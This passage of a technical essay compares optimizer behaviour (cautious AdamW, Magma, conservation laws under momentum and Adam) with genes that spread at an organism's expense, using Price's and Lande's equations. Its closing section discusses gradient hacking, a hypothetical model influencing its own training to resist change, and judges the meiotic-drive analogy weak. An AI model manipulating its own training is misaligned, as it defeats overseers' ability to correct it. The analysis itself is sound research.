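Liang and colleagues prove that, in continuous time with exact gradients, the cautious rule makes both the loss and the optimizer's energy fall, for Adam as well as ordinary momentum. Adam's energy is the loss plus a constant times $\sum_i m_i^2/\sqrt{v_i}$, where $m_i$ and $v_i$ are its averages of slopes and squared slopes. This energy falls even without the cautious rule, as long as the average of slopes updates at least a quarter as fast as the average of squared slopes. At the default settings, it updates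 a hundred times as fast. Adam therefore has a function that falls in continuous time with exact gradients, although the equations for Adam at the edge of stability do not provide one.

Liang and colleagues prove that a short enough cautious step lowers the loss at least as much as an ordinary step from the same point. If the curvature is limited, a stricter version of the rule that also blocks moves too long for their slope ensures that the loss never rises. But these results do not show that a cautious optimizer does better over a whole run, because the two optimizers are at different points after one step. Liang and colleagues note that it is easy to construct losses on which either one does better.

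The rule also allows some uphill moves, because the cautious version of AdamW still shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even where this raises the loss. The method in *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shrinks only the weights that the optimizer's update is already moving toward zero. The paper reports a lower final loss than AdamW on held-out data at four model sizes, from 111 million to 2 billion parameters.

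For Muon, blocking single weights makes less sense in theory, because a weight that moves uphill can offset the effects of other weights and let the whole matrix take a longer step. Even so, Liang and colleagues found in a preliminary test on a 100-million-parameter model that the cautious rule improved Muon. They suggest applying the rule to combinations of parameters in future work.

### What the mask detects in a language model

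The proofs use the gradient of the full loss, but the software compares each update with the gradient on the current mini-batch. It can therefore block an update that would lower the full loss and allow one that would raise it.

In a 100-million-parameter language model, the share of parameters that passed the test fell from 100% to about 55% early in training and stayed there. Liang and colleagues describe the rest as parameters whose momentum opposes the gradient. The 55% figure is the nearest transformer counterpart to Lan and colleagues' finding that slightly more than half of parameters help, but the two figures measure different things because Lan and colleagues used slopes on the whole training set.

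Suppose the slopes were pure noise, following a bell curve around zero and independent from one mini-batch to the next. With a momentum of 0.9, a short calculation shows that the update would still point downhill on the current mini-batch about 64% of the time, because the current slope is part of the momentum average. The measured share of 55% is lower, which could mean that slopes tend to reverse from one step to the next, as they do when parameters swing across valleys. It could also mean that a few very large slopes dominate the average, so the current slope rarely decides its sign. Either way, the 55% figure does not show that 45% of the parameters were raising the loss on the full data.

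### Small gains after careful tuning

Liang and colleagues tuned AdamW and its cautious version separately at four model sizes. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (Joo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) independently compared Adam with cautious Adam. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Comparison | Parameters | Ordinary | Cautious | Change |
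|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 130 million | 27.39 | 27.30 | −0.3% |
| | 300 million | 18.30 | 18.28 | −0.1% |
| | 520 million | 15.07 | 14.92 | −1.0% |
| | 1.2 billion | 11.36 | 11.32 | −0.3% |
| Joo and colleagues | 60 million | 30.79 | 29.70 | −3.5% |
| | 130 million | 24.77 | 23.59 | −4.8% |
| | 350 million | 18.42 | 18.58 | +0.9% |
| | 1 billion | 16.35 | 15.92 | −2.6% |

Joo and colleagues found larger gains at three sizes and slightly worse results at the fourth. They tried only five learning rates, so less precise tuning may explain some of the difference. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) also tried cautious AdamW and found its results effectively indistinguishable from the baseline.

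Such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed in a widely used setup for a 100-million-parameter model. They list cautious AdamW among the optimizers for which earlier work claimed a twofold speedup. In their tests on models of up to 520 million parameters, cautious AdamW performed slightly but consistently better than well-tuned AdamW, except in the smallest experiment, where it was slightly behind. Optimizers that treat each parameter separately, including cautious AdamW, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW.

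The best momentum setting also changed in Liang and colleagues' search. AdamW did best with 0.9 at every size, while the cautious version did best with 0.95 at the smallest size and 0.98 at the other three. Raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.98 increases the lag from 9 steps to 49. The mask may make this longer memory more useful by blocking some of the overshooting that comes with it.

Lion gained more than AdamW. On a 100-million-parameter model, the best perplexity fell from 21.4 to 19.8 for Lion and from 19.0 to 18.7 for AdamW. The cautious version of Lion also trained stably at a learning rate at which the ordinary version diverged. These results fit Lion's tendency to keep moving uphill for much longer than Adam does.

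### Blocking moves at random

Joo and colleagues also tested whether it matters which updates an optimizer skips. Their SkipUpdate method divides the network into blocks of parameters. At each step, it skips each block's update with a probability of one half and doubles the updates it keeps. The optimizer still updates its running averages for every block.

Applying SkipUpdate to RMSProp, which has no momentum and therefore makes no uphill moves on the current mini-batch, lowered the perplexity of a 130-million-parameter language model from 22.64 to 21.81. Skipping updates to random individual parameters instead of whole blocks lowered it to 21.73. An optimizer can thus benefit from skipping half of its moves even when none of them point uphill on the gradient it uses. This makes it harder to attribute the gains of cautious optimizers solely to the removal of harmful moves.

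Joo and colleagues explain the benefit through curvature. Let $\Delta_b$ be the ordinary change to block $b$, and let $H_b$ be the part of the Hessian that describes curvature within that block. If each block moves with probability $p$ and its step is divided by $p$, the average loss after a step is approximately

$$L(w + \Delta) + \frac{1-p}{2p}\sum_b \Delta_b^\top H_b\,\Delta_b$$

With $p = \tfrac12$, the second term is half the sum. Random skipping leaves the average movement unchanged but makes each step more erratic, which raises the loss more where it is sharply curved. Joo and colleagues argue that this steers training toward flatter regions. Bouncing at the edge of stability has a similar effect.

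The second method, Magma, combines random skipping with a measure of agreement between a block's momentum and its current gradient. Blocks where the two agree take longer steps, but the difference is modest. At the paper's settings, Magma would multiply a block's step by 0.62 if the two agreed perfectly at every step and by 0.38 if they disagreed completely, so it shortens uphill moves but does not eliminate them.

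Even so, Magma did better than the cautious rule in Joo and colleagues' language-model tests. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 16.35 with Adam, 15.92 with cautious Adam and 13.71 with Adam plus Magma. Magma gave no clear improvement over AdamW on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Joo and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the uneven curvature found in transformers.

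## Can one component grow at another's cost while the loss stays the same?

One component can contribute more and another less without changing the loss, because many parameter settings give the same loss. The optimizer helps determine which of these settings training reaches. Adam's scaling can greatly change how much each component contributes, but the contributions also depend on the starting point, even under plain gradient descent.

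### Players with the same payoff

Game theory can model each component of a network as a player whose move is a choice of its own parameters and whose payoff is minus the loss. Every player receives the same payoff, so this is an identical-interest game, and no player can gain payoff at another's expense. A component's share of the network's computation can still grow while another's shrinks, because the payoff does not depend on which component performs the computation.

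*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) treats neural network training as a game. For each unit, one player chooses the weights leading into it, and that player's payoff is minus the loss. Auxiliary players supply straight-line approximations to the loss and to each unit's response. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own choice. The paper proves that, for networks with smooth, convex responses and no limits on the weights, the game's Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the points where the gradient of the loss is zero.

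A point where no single parameter change lowers the loss may still be a poor one. With the loss $\tfrac12a^2 + 2ab + \tfrac12b^2$, changing either parameter alone from $a = b = 0$ cannot lower the loss, but raising $a$ by $x$ and lowering $b$ by $x$ lowers it by $x^2$. Players with identical interests can therefore get stuck when improvement requires a joint move.

Unequal step sizes do not give the players opposed interests. If player $i$ has step size $\eta_i$, its update is the same as a step of size 1 on a private loss of $\eta_iL$. Multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change which of two outcomes has the lower loss. This is a case of what game theorists call a potential game. In the definition that Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) give in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, there is one function $\phi$ and a positive number $\alpha_i$ for each player,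 such that

$$\text{change in } \phi = \alpha_i \times \text{change in player } i\text{'s own loss}$$

whenever player $i$ alone changes its choice. Here $\phi$ is the shared loss and $\alpha_i$ is $1/\eta_i$. The argument assumes that each update follows the true slope. Adam's average update can point the wrong way when mini-batches are noisy and skewed, so in that case the match is only approximate.

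Two players can jointly descend a single function even when their interests are completely opposed, so a falling function is limited evidence of shared interests. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game in which one player controls $x$ and has loss $x^2+y^2$, while the other controls $y$ and has loss $-(x^2+y^2)$. When each player descends its own loss, together they perform plain gradient descent on $x^2-y^2$. In a network, the components' interests coincide because each component's own loss is the shared loss, which is a stronger condition than jointly descending one function.

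Learning rates can also affect where the players end up. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) simulates two players who each choose an angle. Each player's loss is low when it is near its own target angle and far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria, and making one player's learning rate ten times the other's changed which starting points led to which equilibrium.

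The two players have different costs, but both players' slopes come from one function. Its value is −2.19 at one equilibrium and −1.45 at the other. If a network's loss has valleys of different depths, unequal step sizes could likewise change the final loss as well as the shares.

In general games, learning rates can make a stable equilibrium unstable, according to *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020). With a shared loss and small enough steps, they cannot make an isolated minimum unstable, because the loss falls along the path for any such step sizes.

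### The same output from different shares

Suppose a network's output is $a + 0.1b$, the right answer is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(a+0.1b-1)^2$. Both parameters start at zero. The slope for $b$ is always a tenth of the slope for $a$, so plain gradient descent moves $b$ a tenth as far. An optimizer with equal-sized steps moves both parameters the same distance. With small steps, the results are:

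| | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | Share of output from $b$ | Loss contribution of $a$ | Loss contribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.990 | 0.099 | 1% | −0.495 | −0.005 |
| Equal-sized steps | 0.909 | 0.909 | 9% | −0.455 | −0.045 |

The final loss is zero in both cases, but with equal-sized steps, $b$ supplies about nine times as much of the output and $a$ supplies correspondingly less. The increase in $b$'s share is due entirely to the optimizer.

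Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp reach the equal-sized solution in a class of problems that includes this one. They also show that heavy-ball momentum, Nesterov momentum and plain mini-batch descent reach the same solution as gradient descent. Each update in these last three methods is a combination of gradients, and here every gradient moves $b$ a tenth as far as $a$, so momentum may overshoot but does not change the final shares.

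Different momentum for the two parameters would change the shares. At a very small learning rate, a momentum of 0.9 for $b$ and none for $a$ makes $b$'s long-run steps ten times as long, which again gives $b$ about 9% of the output. Lan and colleagues' experiment, which changed one layer's lag, involved a similar difference in step length.

Once training reaches the line $a + 0.1b = 1$, the gradient is zero, so nothing restores the shares that plain gradient descent would have produced. Adding a small penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss would restore them, because the penalized loss is lowest where $b$ is a tenth of $a$. AdamW's weight decay would not, because it shrinks both parameters by the same fraction, so equal parameters stay equal.

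Larger networks can also reach a similar loss with different weights. Schuurmans and Zinkevich trained networks with regret matching, a learning rule from game theory. Its training loss was competitive with that of standard optimizers, but the resulting networks were sparser, with more weights at zero.

### Why gradient descent keeps certain balances

In the example, raising $a$ by 0.1 and lowering $b$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the loss stays the same. The gradient has no component along this flat direction, so plain gradient descent never changes $b - 0.1a$, at any learning rate. Momentum starting from rest doesn't change it either, but equal-sized steps in $a$ and $b$ do.

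Neural networks have flat directions because one layer can compensate for another. Suppose a signal passes through a weight $v$ in one layer and a weight $u$ in the next, so that the output depends only on the product $uv$. Doubling $u$ and halving $v$ has no effect on the loss. More generally, multiplying $u$ by $e^s$ and $v$ by $e^{-s}$ has no effect for any $s$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is zero. At $s=0$ this gives

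$$u\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} - v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0$$

Under gradient flow, the limit of plain gradient descent with very small steps, $\dot u = -\partial L/\partial u$ and $\dot v = -\partial L/\partial v$. Substituting these gives a conservation law:

$$u\,\dot u - v\,\dot v = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(u^2 - v^2\right) = 0$$

The two weights can grow or shrink, but the difference between their squares, here called the imbalance, stays at its starting value. This holds for any data and any smooth loss that depends on $uv$.

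*Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024) applies the same reasoning to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Under gradient flow, the sum of each hidden unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant. Its incoming weights therefore cannot grow unless its outgoing weights grow too.

### What momentum does to the balances

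Momentum removes many of these laws. Marcotte and colleagues count the independent laws in two-layer networks with $r$ hidden units, provided that $r$ is small enough compared with the number of inputs and outputs in the linear case:

| Network | Laws under gradient flow | Laws under momentum | Example with $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $r(r+1)/2$ | $r(r-1)/2$ | 55 and 45 |
| ReLU | $r$ | 0 | 10 and 0 |

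The laws that survive in linear networks also involve the velocities and the time since training began.

The loss of a law does not show how far the imbalance moves. We can estimate that from the equation for a rolling ball with mass $m$ that describes momentum at small learning rates. Let $h = u^2 - v^2$. Multiplying the equation for $u$ by $u$ and the equation for $v$ by $v$, and then subtracting, cancels the slopes and leaves

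$$m\,\ddot h + \dot h = 2m\left(\dot u^2 - \dot v^2\right)$$

The imbalance changes when one weight moves faster than the other. If the weights start and end at rest, adding this up over training gives

$$\left|h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}\right| = 2m\left|\int\left(\dot u^2 - \dot v^2\right)dt\right| \le 2m\left(L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}}\right)$$

The inequality holds because the fall in loss equals the energy lost to friction, which is the sum of all squared speeds over time. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, $m$ is 0.1, so the imbalance can change by at most a fifth of the fall in loss.

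For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$ and training starts at $u = 1$ and $v = 0$. Each method in this table brings the loss to zero:

| Method | Final $u$ | Final $v$ | Imbalance | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Momentum of 0.9, learning rate 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.80 | about 0.92 | 2.20 |
| Sign descent with very small steps | 1.62 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 3 |

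Momentum shrinks the imbalance by about 8%, while sign descent more than doubles it.

Plain gradient descent with steps of ordinary size does not conserve the imbalance exactly either. If $f'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product $uv$, each step multiplies the imbalance by

$$1 - \eta^2 f'^2$$

This agrees with *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), which notes that each finite step can introduce an error proportional to the square of the step size. With a learning rate of 0.01, which gives the same long-run step length as the momentum example, the imbalance falls by only about 0.4% over the whole run. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, under suitable assumptions, the laws still hold approximately for mini-batch descent, again with an error that scales with the square of the step size.

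The change can be much larger at the edge of stability. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study the same loss with a general target $y$. They show that bouncing across the valley pushes the two weights toward balance. At a solution the largest curvature is

$$u^2 + v^2 = \sqrt{h^2 + 4y^2}$$

so a more unbalanced solution is sharper, and a large learning rate can make it unstable. The push stops when the bouncing stops, which can leave some imbalance. A change in balance under momentum or Adam is therefore only partly due to the optimizer if plain gradient descent at a realistic learning rate would change it too.

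### What Adam does to the balances

With one weight in each layer, sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, changes both weights at the same speed, so very small steps conserve $|u| - |v|$ instead of $u^2 - v^2$. In the example, this difference stays at 1. For larger two-layer linear networks and for attention layers, Marcotte and colleagues found by computation that sign descent has no conservation laws.

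Adam breaks the balances because it scales different parameters differently. Singh proves that dividing the whole gradient by one positive number, even one that changes during training, changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path. A version of Adam with one shared denominator would therefore keep the balances in the limit of small steps and no momentum.

Shifting scale between $u$ and $v$ does not change the network's output, so it does not by itself increase the component's share. But it affects how quickly the component responds to later training, because under gradient flow $uv$ changes at a rate proportional to $u^2+v^2$. If training continued on new data with plain gradient descent, the sign descent solution in the table would respond about a third faster than the gradient flow solution.

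### What plain gradient descent already allows

Plain gradient descent can reach the same shares as Adam if it starts from a different point. In the example with output $a + 0.1b$, it reaches $a = b = 0.909$ when it starts from $a = 0$ and $b = 0.818$. Using Adam therefore has the same effect on the shares as starting plain gradient descent with a larger $b$.

Head starts matter more when weights multiply each other. Suppose the output is $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$ and the right answer is 1. Both weights of component 1 start at 0.02, and both weights of component 2 start at 0.01. Plain gradient descent increases all four weights by the same percentage at each step, so component 1's weights stay twice as large as component 2's. The results are:

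| Method | Weights of component 1 | Weights of component 2 | Shares of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.894 | 0.447 | 80% and 20% |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.894 | 0.447 | 80% and 20% |
| Sign descent | 0.712 | 0.702 | 51% and 49% |

Component 1 grows faster under plain gradient descent because its larger weights make each other's slopes steeper. Its size therefore affects its growth only through the slope of the shared loss. Heavy-ball momentum preserves component 1's advantage exactly if both components start with zero velocity. Sign descent almost removes the advantage because it changes every weight by the same amount at each step.

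So if a component ends up with a large share because it started slightly ahead, that isn't evidence of a problem with momentum or Adam. To measure the optimizer's effect, one would also train with plain gradient descent from the same starting point, then compare the difference between the two runs with the spread across several random starting points.

### Traps that need no momentum

John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes a more dramatic way for part of a system to gain, using the example of a ball rolling down a bumpy surface. Only the bumps that steer the ball along their own sides keep influencing its path. If the ball's path also makes these bumps taller, they can eventually form walls that keep the ball from reaching much lower ground. Wentworth calls such self-reinforcing patterns demons.

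A forum reader wrote a toy model in reply, with the loss

$$L(x) = -x_0 + \varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j\,s_j(x)$$

where each $s_j$ is a repeating pattern of hills and valleys made from random waves, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The first term always favors increasing $x_0$. Each of the other coordinates sets the height of one pattern.

In the published run, $x_0$ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other coordinates wandered. Then several of the others grew rapidly, and after about 4,000 steps the search was stuck in a local valley. The optimizer took fixed-length steps down the gradient and added random noise of about the same size. It used no momentum and scaled every coordinate equally, so the effect can occur without momentum or Adam's separate step sizes.

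The formula shows how growth can reinforce itself. Where $s_j$ is negative, increasing $x_j$ lowers the loss. It also deepens the valleys of that pattern, which makes the search more likely to stay where $s_j$ is negative. This growth follows the slope of the shared loss. It ends in a local minimum, but plain gradient descent can end in one too.

Another reader asked Wentworth how demons differ from ordinary local minima. Wentworth answered that bumps compete to steer the path, but was unsure which properties of a surface make this happen. A critic of the toy model suspected that the search gets caught on the first suitable ridge, without any competition. The model also has a built-in link between each coordinate and the height of its pattern, so it shows that such traps are possible but not how common they are in neural networks. Momentum could help a search escape by carrying it over walls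 that are still low.

### When a share becomes costly

A gain in share costs nothing while the data stay the same, but it can matter when they change. Suppose that in the example with output $a + 0.1b$, the numbers 1 and 0.1 are inputs that $a$ and $b$ multiply. After training, one of the inputs changes while the right answer remains 1:

| Change | Loss with shares from gradient descent | Loss with shares from equal-sized steps |
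|---|---|---|
| Input to $b$ falls from 0.1 to 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0041 |
| Input to $b$ rises from 0.1 to 1 | 0.0040 | 0.33 |
| Input to $a$ falls from 1 to 0 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

A large share for $b$ is harmful if the input to $b$ becomes unreliable but helpful if the input to $a$ disappears, so neither division of the work is safer in every case.

When some weights grow in place of others, accuracy can fall even on new examples from the same source. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem in which one feature always equals the label, +1 or −1. Two more features always equal 1, and each of the rest appears in only one training example. Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp give every feature that appears in training a weight of the same size. On a new example, only the three shared features affect the result. Their contributions add up to 3 units for a positive example and 1 unit for a negative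 one, so the classifier labels everything positive and gets 40% wrong if 60% of new examples are positive.

Gradient descent puts more weight on the reliable feature and makes no errors if the training set has more than a third as many positive examples as negative ones. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. But the problem is an extreme case, built so that equal weights fail. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) found that, in simulations with other data, adaptive methods predicted better than gradient descent more often than not.

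Further training may remove the loss only until the input to $b$ changes again. If that input falls to 0, training raises $a$ to 1 and the loss returns to zero. But the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero while its input is 0, so without weight decay $b$ stays near 0.909. If the input later returns to 0.1, the output rises to about 1.09 and the loss is 0.0041 again. If $a$ and $b$ had started with the shares from plain gradient descent, the same sequence would raise the output only to 1.01.

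## Are these departures like the ways in which genes spread at an organism's expense?

These departures are mostly unlike the ways in which genes spread at an organism's expense. Some genes spread even though they harm the organisms that carry them, because more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit them. Momentum, Adam's scaling and Muon's mixing give no component a comparable advantage, because everything they add to a parameter's movement comes from slopes of the shared loss. The nearest exception is Adam's slight bias toward common examples, which lets a component grow past its best size, but only by a limited amount.

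### Selection and transmission

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait, from parents to offspring, into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let $q_i$ be parent $i$'s share of the population and $z_i$ its trait, such as height. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. Because $w$ averages 1,

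$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The covariance is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers systematic differences between parents and their offspring.

Suppose one plant is 10 cm tall and has one offspring, while another is 20 cm tall and has three. Every offspring grows 1 cm shorter than its parent. The average height rises from 15 cm in the parents to 16.5 cm in the offspring. Selection adds 2.5 cm and transmission removes 1 cm.

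The equation is true of every population because it only rearranges definitions, and some critics have called it empty for that reason. Gardner answers that its value lies in defining selection exactly, and that predicting evolution requires further assumptions. The same limit applies to comparisons with optimizers, because two processes can both fit the equation and still work differently.

### How a trait can evolve against its own selection

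Lande (2022), in *Theoretical Population Biology*, describes a more specific equation, first published in 1979, that does predict evolution:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W$$

Here $\bar z$ lists the population's average traits and $\bar W$ is its average fitness. Each entry of the gradient measures how fitness changes with one trait while the others stay fixed. The diagonal entries of the matrix $G$ measure how much inherited variation each trait has, and the other entries measure how much pairs of traits vary together through inheritance, often because one gene affects several traits.

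The genetic covariance matrix $G$ multiplies the fitness gradient just as a preconditioner multiplies the loss gradient. Because a covariance matrix cannot give a negative variance in any direction, the response to selection never points downhill in fitness. But a single trait can still move opposite to its own component of the fitness gradient, just as a single weight under Muon can move up its own loss slope.

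Suppose a bacterium's fitness has a slope of 0.3 for swimming speed and 0.1 for growth rate, and that inherited changes which raise one usually lower the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta\,\text{swimming} \\ \Delta\,\text{growth} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 \\ -0.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

Growth slows even though faster growth would increase fitness. The change in swimming adds 0.066 to log fitness and slower growth subtracts 0.014, so the bacteria still become fitter.

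The numbers above are invented, but Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues observed this pattern in the bacterium *E. coli* (*Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, 2017). They let colonies spread through soft agar, took cells from the outer edge and used them to start new colonies. In their simulations, faster swimming and faster growth each made a colony spread faster. In a rich medium, the colonies' speed rose by nearly half over the first five rounds, and the evolved bacteria swam faster but grew more slowly. In a poor medium, speed roughly tripled over ten rounds, and the bacteria grew faster but swam more slowly. They traced the trade-off to mutations that improved one trait and worsened the other.

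A mutation that speeds up swimming and slows growth spreads because cells that have it reach the edge of the colony sooner. Both daughter cells inherit the mutation when a cell divides, so it has no advantage beyond its effect on the cell, and no genes are in conflict.

The effect also appears within a single generation. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, analyzes 94 bugs collected after a storm, of which 39 had survived. With other measurements held fixed, a larger thorax made survival more likely, yet the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the whole group. In standardized units, direct selection on the thorax contributed +0.58 to this difference. Strong selection for smaller wings contributed −0.53, because bugs with small wings tend to have small thoraxes, and two other traits contributed −0.12. The total is close to the measured difference of −0.06, which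 is too small to be statistically clear. The analysis covers only survival and does not measure what offspring inherited.

*Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that traits in natural populations often evolve opposite to the predicted direction because they are correlated with unmeasured traits. Someone who looked at only one trait, or one weight, could easily mistake this for harm to the whole organism or model.

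Lande's result assumes a constant environment and constant inherited variation. Average fitness can fall if the environment changes, or if the value of a trait depends on how common it is, as when males compete for mates. Ordinary training on fixed data has no counterpart to the second exception, because the loss depends only on the network's own parameters. Chance can also lower a small population's average fitness for a while, much as a step on an unrepresentative mini-batch can raise a network's loss.

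### A gene that spreads while harming its carriers

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, and meiosis, the cell division that leads to sperm and eggs, normally passes each copy to half of them. The transmission term is then zero on average, so *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* leaves it out. The paper adds that this omission would be a disadvantage for studying meiotic drive, in which one copy of a gene gets into more than half of the sperm or eggs.

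Suppose a rare gene enters 90% of a carrier's sperm or eggs instead of 50%, and lowers the carrier's fitness by 20%. The biased inheritance multiplies its copies by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the harm multiplies them by 0.8. Each generation therefore has

$$1.8 \times 0.8 = 1.44$$

times as many copies as the last. At this rate the gene goes from one copy in 10,000 to one in 100 in about 13 generations. While it is rare, it would spread at any cost to its carriers below about 44%.

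Price's equation separates the effect of selection from that of biased transmission. If 1% of gene copies are of the driving type, about 2% of organisms carry one. Selection against the carriers lowers the driving type's share by 0.2 percentage points and biased transmission raises it by 0.64 points, so the share grows to about 1.44%.

If two copies do no more harm than one, the gene eventually replaces the ordinary version entirely. Every organism then has two identical copies, so the gene no longer has a transmission advantage, but every organism's fitness is still 20% lower. In each generation along the way, the organisms would have done better without the gene.

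Gardner and Ubeda (2017) list several ways in which genes spread at an organism's expense. In maize, a chromosome structure called Ab10 preferentially enters the egg cell. In mice, a group of genes called the t-haplotype makes sperm that lack it unviable. Driving genes reduce their carriers' fertility, and those that act like the t-haplotype often reduce fertility or survival.

By Gardner and Ubeda's definition, two genes in the same organism conflict when a change in the organism would leave more copies of one and fewer of the other, counting copies in relatives. Biased inheritance is one source of this conflict, but it can also occur when inheritance is fair.

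For example, suppose a male has siblings who share his mother but not his father. A gene on his X chromosome came from his mother, so each sibling has a 1 in 2 chance of carrying a copy. For a gene on an ordinary chromosome the chance is 1 in 4, because the gene is as likely to have come from his father. If helping his siblings lowers his reproductive success by 0.4 units and raises theirs by 1 unit, the net effect is +0.1 for the X-linked gene, so selection on that gene favors helping, and −0.15 for the other gene, so selection on it opposes helping.

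Components of a network cannot have opposed interests in this sense, because they all have the same loss.

Gardner and Ubeda also explain why opposite movements are weak evidence of conflict. If the organisms in a population are too small, a mutation that makes them slightly too large can still spread. Selection then favors mutations in other genes that reduce body size. These mutations change body size in opposite directions, but both bring the organism closer to its best size. Momentum produces a similar pattern when one parameter overshoots and others move to compensate.

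### Where Frank's law puts momentum

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends Price's equation to optimizers. Frank writes every update as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

where $\theta$ is a list of traits or parameters. The force $f$ is the slope of performance, which for a network is the downhill slope of the loss. The metric $M$ rescales and mixes these slopes, the bias $b$ covers other systematic changes, and $\xi$ is noise.

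In Frank's derivation, the selection term of Price's equation becomes $Mf$ and the transmission term becomes $b$. For a population, $M$ is the covariance matrix of the traits and $f$ contains the slopes of fitness, so the $Mf$ part is Lande's equation. Frank then replaces the population with a single list of parameters and lets the designer choose $M$.

| Process | Metric $M$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|
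| Natural selection | Covariances between traits | Transmission effects |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the Hessian | None |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | Learning rate | Shrinkage toward zero |
| Heavy-ball momentum | Learning rate times $1-\beta$ | Average of past slopes |
| Adam | Learning rate divided by the root of the average squared slope | Average of past slopes, rescaled |

Momentum thus appears in the same column as biased transmission, but this doesn't establish that it favors some parameters as meiotic drive favors some genes, because an effect's place in the law depends partly on how the terms are grouped. Frank divides the bias into a part linked to performance and a part independent of it. He puts plain momentum in the independent part and Adam's momentum in the linked part, although both use the same running average of slopes.

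Whether the effect of meiotic drive appears in the selection term or the transmission term also depends on which units we count. The calculation above counted organisms as the units that reproduce. If we count gene copies instead, each driving copy has a fitness of 1.44 and produces identical copies, so the whole increase belongs to the selection term and the transmission term is zero.

Momentum and the gene get their push from different sources, however the bookkeeping is done. Momentum's bias term is a weighted sum of past slopes of the loss, each of which was the force at an earlier step. The gene's advantage, a factor of 1.8, does not include any past or present slope of the organism's fitness.

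The difference becomes clear if we change how much a component helps the network, or how much a gene helps its carrier. In the table, we assume small steps along exact gradients, a momentum of 0.9, a component that starts at rest, and a gene that stays rare.

| Effect on the whole | Component under momentum | Driving gene |
|---|---|---|
| None at any time | Does not move | Multiplies by 1.8 each generation |
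| Helpful for a long time, then none | Moves nine more times its last step in total, then stops | Keeps multiplying by 1.8 |
| Harmful from the start | Shrinks | Multiplies by 1.44 if it costs its carrier 20% |

Momentum can carry a component uphill only until the influence of past slopes fades, and under these conditions the component can raise the loss by no more than its own movement has already lowered it. A gene can spread at its organism's expense without any such limit on the harm it does.

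Frank's law still helps separate these cases. Adam's scaling and Muon's mixing belong in the metric, where they can change the speed or direction of the response to the shared loss. But the analysis of Adam's bias assumes very large mini-batches, which leaves out noise, so it misses Adam's tendency to settle slightly away from the lowest loss.

### Meiotic drive and gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is AI researchers' term for the worry that a model might influence its own training. In notes written in 2022 and published in 2025, an evolutionary biologist distinguished two forms of it and compared them to conflicts inside organisms. A model that pursued its own goal would resemble a cancer, while a circuit that only resisted change would resemble meiotic drive. The biologist labeled these ideas speculation.

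The second comparison is weaker than it looks because a driving gene becomes more common every generation until it has replaced the alternative, while a circuit that resists change does not grow. The circuit may resist change because every small change to it raises the loss, but then it is at an ordinary local minimum, where plain gradient descent would also leave it. Or it may stay the same because it receives no updates.

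The notes also describe how recombination keeps most genes useful to the organism. It shuffles genes into new combinations each generation, so a gene doesn't always have the same partners and spreads over the long run mainly by working well in many different organisms. The biologist saw no direct counterpart to this shuffling in gradient descent.

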